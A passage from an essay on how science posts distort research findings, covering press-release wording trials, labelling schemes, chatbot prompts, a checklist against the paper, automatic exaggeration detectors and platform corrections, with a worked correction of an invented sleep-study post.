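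The Los Angeles Times' *Americans increasingly fear violence from people who are mentally ill. They shouldn’t* (2019) covered the same survey research with a more defensible headline. Its advice not to be afraid can be good even if the average risk is higher, because most patients are never violent.

*Mental Illness and Gun Violence*, an article in a psychiatric journal, criticises messages that oversimplify the facts to reduce stigma. It also questions whether complicated statistics can compete with a memorable case such as the 2011 shooting in Tucson, Arizona. If that is right, replacing a frightening falsehood with a reassuring one may achieve very little.

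*Implications of Educating the Public on Mental Illness, Violence, and Stigma* tested how people respond to learning about the link between mental illness and violence. Participants in a programme on the subject became more fearful and more supportive of coercive treatment than a comparison group. True information can therefore increase stigma, so a writer with no particular reason to mention violence could reasonably leave it out of a post about schizophrenia.

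If a post about a study of violence denies the link between mental illness and violence, readers who later see the numbers may stop trusting the source, and families may miss a risk that treatment could reduce. The post can give the higher relative risk together with the low absolute one: "People with schizophrenia are violent more often than other people, but most never are, and psychosis accounts for less than a tenth of violence in most estimates."

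No one seems to have measured how often chatbots deny the link between mental illness and violence. A user who asks for a "non-stigmatising" post might well get a denial, just as one who asks for a "catchy" post might get an exaggeration. Someone who checks a draft only for words that make patients sound dangerous would miss the denial.

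## Preventing and correcting the errors

A writer who finds one error in a draft still has to look for the others. Among the human-written reports that Wührl and colleagues examined, 196 were both more general and more sensational than the papers they covered, and 146 were both more general and more certain. Given how common each change was, chance alone would have produced about 190 and 145 such reports. Noisy ratings could be hiding a weak link between the errors, but a post that describes the right population may well still overstate the certainty of the finding.

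People can prevent or correct errors when they write the press release, when they draft the post, and after the post is out.

### Wording and labelling press releases

The trial in *Claims of causality in health news* tested whether changing a press release changes the news. Between September 2016 and May 2017, nine UK press offices sent the researchers health press releases just before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each of 312 releases to one of four groups:

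- For 64 releases, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the study design, with "may" or "associated with" for a correlation and a causal verb for an experiment.
- For 79, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause.
- For 80, they suggested both.
- For 89, they suggested an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Press officers could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. Coders who didn't know the groups then read 2,257 news stories about the studies.

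| Share of news with | Suggestion made, against not made (randomised) | Wording present in the release, against absent (not randomised) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| A statement about whether the study showed a cause | 15% against 10% | 20% against under 1% |

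In the randomised comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. When releases got both suggestions, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups. The differences in the last column are much larger, but they are correlations. Press officers may word releases more carefully when they work with careful researchers, who may also be careful when they talk to reporters.

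The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because many press officers were already cautious and others rejected the suggestions. In the groups that received wording suggestions, 76% of final release headlines matched the evidence, compared with 70% in the other groups. Even if the wording of releases caused the whole 28-point gap in news headlines (60% against 32%), improving 6% of releases would improve only about 2% of news headlines (0.06 × 28 ≈ 1.7 points). The small result is therefore compatible with press releases strongly influencing the news.

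The trial found no sign that cautious press releases get less coverage, since 55% of releases made the news with or without wording suggestions. But the confidence interval includes a fall to about 46% and a rise to about 61%, so a moderate loss remains possible. Releases that contained a sentence about causality got more coverage than those that didn't (66% against 52%), but that comparison wasn't randomised. In the randomised comparison, the figures were 53% and 56%.

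Publicity about exaggeration may also make press officers more careful. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015, just after Sumner and colleagues published their widely discussed study of exaggeration. Among 98 releases about observational studies whose papers had made no causal claim, the share that added one fell from 28% to 13%. A similar count for 2011 gave 19%, so the 2014 share may simply have been unusually high.

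Better press releases can't help someone who pastes the abstract straight into a chatbot. About 40% of the 168 observational papers that Bratton and colleagues started with already made a causal claim. Journal editors and reviewers are best placed to fix those claims.

Press officers can also label their releases. The Science Media Centre, a UK organisation that helps journalists cover science, describes its scheme in *AMS press release labelling system for new medical research* (2024). Labels at the top of a release state whether the research is peer-reviewed, what type of study it is, and whether the researchers studied people, animals, human embryos or cells. The guidance also tells press officers not to write "X causes Y" or "X should be banned" about an observational study. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Communicating medical science*, which announced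 it.

If the invented sleep study were peer-reviewed, its release would carry the labels "Peer-reviewed", "Observational study" and "People". These would give a writer reason to question the verb "makes", and similar labels on a mouse study would make it hard to overlook that it was done in mice. But the label "People" doesn't rule out the word "teenagers", and none of the labels covers the size of the effect, its uncertainty or the difference between men and women.

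It isn't clear how much the labels change what press officers write. Lethbridge, a press officer at the Science Media Centre, surveyed 29 press officers who used them, and most reported little or no difference. Five (17%) thought the labels had or might have changed their language, and ten thought the same about their use of caveats. One described checking the labels when a draft headline sounded too certain and softening it if the study was observational. These are impressions from people who chose to answer, and nobody compared their press releases from before and after they started using the labels. Almost all of them did find the labels quick to use.

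### Prompts, and a check against the paper

A writer who uses a chatbot can try to prevent errors with a better prompt. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025) tested seven prompts on six open models, using the abstracts of eight papers on yeast biotechnology. The simplest prompt was "Summarise:" followed by the abstract. Other prompts gave more detailed instructions, or repeated one or two sentences from the abstract at the end. Repeating sentences made the summaries' wording closer to the abstract's, even when the researchers picked the sentences at random.

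This was a small pilot, and it measured similarity instead of accuracy. "Poor sleep was associated with assault" and "Poor sleep was not associated with assault" differ by one word, so a score based on shared words would rate them as nearly identical. A summary can also score badly because it uses plain language, which is what most people want in a post.

Research with newer models suggests that it is more useful to name the error in the prompt. A general request for accuracy backfired in the test by Peters and Chin-Yee, but unhedged causal claims became rare when Isch and colleagues asked for caution. In the *Trial Files* study, summaries gave the right number of participants about twice as often when the prompt listed the details to include. For the sleep study, a writer could ask for "a post of up to 280 characters that names the participants, gives both percentages, uses the past tense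 and states that the study can't establish a cause".

Whoever writes that prompt has to know that the study can't establish a cause, and the abstract may not mention it. *Less is More* (2026), a paper on training models to summarise research, cites studies that found abstracts with missing harms, inconsistent numbers and conclusions stronger than the evidence. The problem is worst when a trial fails. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that hadn't confirmed their hypothesis. A model told to follow such an abstract closely would repeat the spin in the post.

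The writer therefore needs to check the draft against the full paper. Five checks cover the errors described so far:

| Check | What to find in the paper | What to look for in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | In the methods, whether researchers assigned anyone to anything | A causal verb, or advice that assumes a cause |
| Subjects | In the methods, who or what they studied | A different or broader group, or a percentage attached to the wrong group |
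| Size | In the results, the risk in each group and the period | No number, or a relative number without its baseline |
| Certainty | The confidence interval and the limitations | "Turns out", "proves", "significant", or a present-tense generic |
| Variation | Results by group or study, and a test of the difference | One average for everyone, or a difference the study didn't establish |

Researchers don't seem to have tested this list. An obvious weakness is that people often use a chatbot because they don't have time to read the paper. But the checks require reading only a few parts of it, and should take minutes rather than the three to six hours that Haber and colleagues' reviewers spent judging a study.

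A second chatbot can speed this up if the writer asks it to quote the passage that supports each part of the post. The writer can then search the paper for each quotation, which catches any that the chatbot invented. The writer still has to read the passage, because a number can appear in the paper but mean something different there, as with The Hospitalist's "2.7% increased risk".

### Can software detect exaggeration?

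An automatic detector could check far more posts than people can. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, describes the basic method, which compares a press release with the paper it is about. It would work the same way for a post:

1. Find the sentence that states the main finding in each text.
2. Grade the causal strength of each sentence: 0 for no relation, 1 for a correlation, 2 for a conditional cause and 3 for a cause.
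3. Subtract the paper's grade from the post's grade.

A positive difference means the post exaggerates the finding, zero means the claims are equally strong, and a negative difference means the post understates the finding. If the sleep paper states that poor sleepers "were more likely to report an assault", that claim gets a 1. A post claiming "Bad sleep makes teenagers violent" gets a 3, so the difference is 2 and the detector flags the post.

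Wright also trained models to judge the pair directly by filling in the blank in a prompt such as "Scientists claim A. Reporters claim B. The reporters' claims are ___". Words such as "mistaken" or "false" count as a verdict of exaggeration. This method uses what a model has already learned about language, so it needs fewer expert-labelled examples. Grading each sentence separately worked better, perhaps partly because the experts' own verdicts came from comparing grades.

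The best version of the detector had an average F1 score of 0.61 across the three verdicts. A program that always answered "equally strong" would score only about 0.25, even though it would be right about 61% of the time because most releases match their papers. The detector still makes many mistakes, as did the detectors that Wührl and colleagues tried on tweets and news.

A detector with this accuracy would be hard to use on a whole platform. If 20 of every 100 posts exaggerated, the detector would catch 12 of them but also flag 12 of the 80 accurate posts. Half of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss 8 exaggerated posts.

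The method would also miss some errors even with better models. "Teenagers who sleep badly are more likely to be violent" gets a 1, the same as the paper, although the paper is about a different group. And if the paper's own abstract claims a cause, the abstract and a post that repeats the claim both get a 3, so the detector doesn't flag the post.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address this last problem in *RIGOURATE* by comparing a paper's claims with its own evidence. Their system takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, searches the rest of the paper for relevant text, tables and figures, and scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). In one example, they kept the evidence the same and rewrote the claim. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, while a more modest one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

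James and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with reference scores, where 1 means identical scores. GPT-5-mini reached 0.49, and a smaller model they trained for the task reached 0.58. The reference scores came from eight LLMs, each of which scored a claim using the paper alone and then again with each of the paper's peer reviews. The figures therefore mostly measure agreement between models, though two human evaluators checked 30 claims and agreed with the reference scores fairly well. All the papers were about machine learning, so the system might do worse on a study of patients. They recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, which seems right for posts too.

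Ajdovec and colleagues worked on a narrower problem called outcome switching, in which researchers plan to measure one main outcome but report another. Their program checks whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. "A reduction in depression" and "GDS scores" do, for example, because the GDS is a depression scale. A vote among three small LLMs was right 90% of the time, though always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. About one in ten of the explanations the researchers checked contained made-up content. Older models trained specifically for the task had done better, but on a slightly easier set of examples.

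Newer and larger LLMs will probably beat many of these scores. For now, a detector is more useful to a writer checking one draft than to a platform that labels or hides posts automatically, because the writer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds.

### Corrections and labels on platforms

Other users can reply to a post with a correction. A reply such as "The participants were adults with depression, and the study can't show that sleep was the cause" would correct two errors in the sleep post. But people who saw the post earlier, or who don't open the replies, won't see the correction. The author can reach more people by deleting the post and publishing a corrected one that mentions the mistake.

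Corrections of this kind also need more than a verdict of true or false. Wright argues that such verdicts miss the subtle changes common in reports of research. For example, marking "Sleep and violence are definitely linked" as false would wrongly deny the correlation, but marking it as true would endorse the word "definitely". Quoting the paper and identifying the part of the post that doesn't match it is more helpful.

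Chatbots now write some of these replies. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that users of X can publicly ask its chatbot, Grok, about a post, so people who didn't ask also see the answer. They cite preliminary evidence that such systems can correct dangerous misinformation, but also other work in which LLMs made false claims look credible.

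Platforms and lawmakers have put more effort into labels for AI-generated content. According to DeVerna and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of generative AI in a machine-readable form. It also requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the text labels from 2 August 2026. Whoever uses the AI system to publish the text must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A press officer who approves a chatbot's draft would therefore probably not have to label it.

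Even a label on every AI-written post wouldn't tell readers whether the post describes the study correctly. Readers who took the label as a warning would distrust a chatbot's accurate summary and trust a person's inaccurate, unlabeled claim that "Bad sleep makes teenagers violent." A label such as "Observational study, adults with depression" would be more useful because it describes the research instead of the writing tool.

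DeVerna and colleagues' own proposals, which they published in May 2026 and updated in August, go well beyond labels. They argue that nobody can govern harm from AI health information while it stays invisible. Their main example is a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him. The proposals include:

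- a right for users to get records of their own health conversations with AI systems
- a reporting system for harmful AI advice, like the one for side effects of drugs
- access to data for independent researchers
- labels on AI-generated health content, which platforms would not distribute widely until experts had checked it
- legal liability for chatbots that give medical guidance

Most of these proposals work better against dangerous advice than against distorted research. A doctor can file a report when a man with bromide poisoning goes to hospital, but someone who wrongly concludes from a post that people with schizophrenia are usually violent has no symptoms and no reason to complain. Experts could catch such a post, but there are too few of them to check every post about a study. Giving researchers access to platforms' data seems the most promising proposal for distorted research, because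 they could match posts with papers and count the errors. The EU already requires very large platforms to provide this access, but DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short.

In an October 2026 opinion piece, *Meeting the challenge of health misinformation together*, McLean and Whitty propose that AI health tools state how certain they are, ideally in numbers. This would make the tools easier to test, but a writer could easily misuse the number. If a chatbot is 95% sure that it has summarised the sleep study correctly, that doesn't make the link between sleep and assault any more certain.

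### Correcting the invented post

The five checks can turn the post from the start into an accurate one. This table shows the first few changes:

| Change | Post |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Turns out bad sleep makes teenagers violent. |
| Remove the causal verb | Turns out teenagers who sleep badly are more often violent. |
| Name the subjects and what they reported | Turns out outpatients with depression aged 18–25 who sleep badly more often report committing an assault. |
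| Remove the false certainty | In one study, outpatients with depression aged 18–25 who slept badly more often reported committing an assault. |
| Add the size | In a study of 2,000 outpatients with depression aged 18–25, 6% of poor sleepers and 4% of others reported committing an assault within a year. |

The last version is accurate, but many readers would still infer a cause from it, as they do from other carefully worded correlations. It also gives one average for men and women. Two more sentences deal with those problems:

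> In a study of 2,000 outpatients with depression aged 18–25, 6% of poor sleepers and 4% of the rest reported committing an assault within a year. The study can't show that poor sleep was the cause. The extra assaults were all among men, but it's unclear whether men and women really differ in this way.

This is 275 characters, so it fits a 280-character limit. It leaves out the separate figures for men and women and the relative risk, which readers can work out from the two percentages. It also doesn't mention heavy drinking as a possible explanation, though doing so would help readers see why the cause is uncertain.

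The most serious omission is the confidence interval, which barely excludes the possibility of no difference. Without it, someone who reads "6%" and "4%" might think the gap is firmly established. The writer could put the interval in a reply, but many people would see only the first post. If everything has to fit in one post, I would shorten the last sentence to "Results for men and women may differ" and use the space for "The true gap could be close to zero."
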